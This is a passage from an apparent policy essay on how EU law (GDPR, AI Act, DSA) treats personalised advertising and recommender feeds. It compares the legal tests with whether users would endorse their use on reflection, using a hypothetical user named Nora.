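The proposal omits a relevant measure that its impact assessment had favoured, a general ban on personalised adverts that exploit vulnerabilities. The published text bans targeting only where the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the person is a minor, or where the targeting uses sensitive data such as health information. That might stop a psychiatrist's clinic from targeting people who seem depressed, but not a shop from targeting Nora when she is tired and inclined to spend.

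### Whether any test asks what users would endorse

The legal tests turn on different things, and a user's considered disapproval matters to each of them in a different way.

| Rule | What it mainly turns on | How Nora's disapproval on a calm Sunday would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Consent under the GDPR | Informed choice about data | She can withdraw consent, but her disapproval doesn't make her earlier consent invalid |
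| Manipulation under the AI Act | Significant harm and an impaired decision. Lack of awareness matters for subliminal techniques | Weak evidence that her decision was impaired |
| Deceptive interfaces under the DSA | Free and informed choice | Weak evidence that the design distorted her choice |
| Explaining recommenders under the DSA | Awareness | Not at all |
| A feed without profiling under the DSA | Informed choice | Only if it leads her to switch |
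| Systemic risk under the DSA | Harm across many users | Useful evidence if many users say the same |
| The proposed off switch | Informed choice | Only if it leads her to use the switch |

None of the European rules depends on what the user would endorse. The rules on choice come closest to Dworkin's standard, which regulators can apply without judging how she spends her time.

Legal compliance and user endorsement don't always coincide. If Nora spends half an hour a night on a feed and would not endorse that time on reflection, but she sleeps well enough and can change her settings, the company has probably broken no rule. The rules on systemic risk can still apply to a feed that leaves her anxious and exhausted, even if using it has led her to approve of her evenings. A law based only on endorsement would have trouble with that second case, so harm is a useful test to keep.

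Regulators could still use endorsement as evidence without making it a legal test. The Commission has already criticised TikTok for ignoring night-time use in its risk assessment. The Commission could also expect very large platforms to commission independent breakfast surveys and report the answers. A high rate of regret wouldn't prove serious harm, but it would make it harder for a platform to claim that long sessions show only enjoyment.
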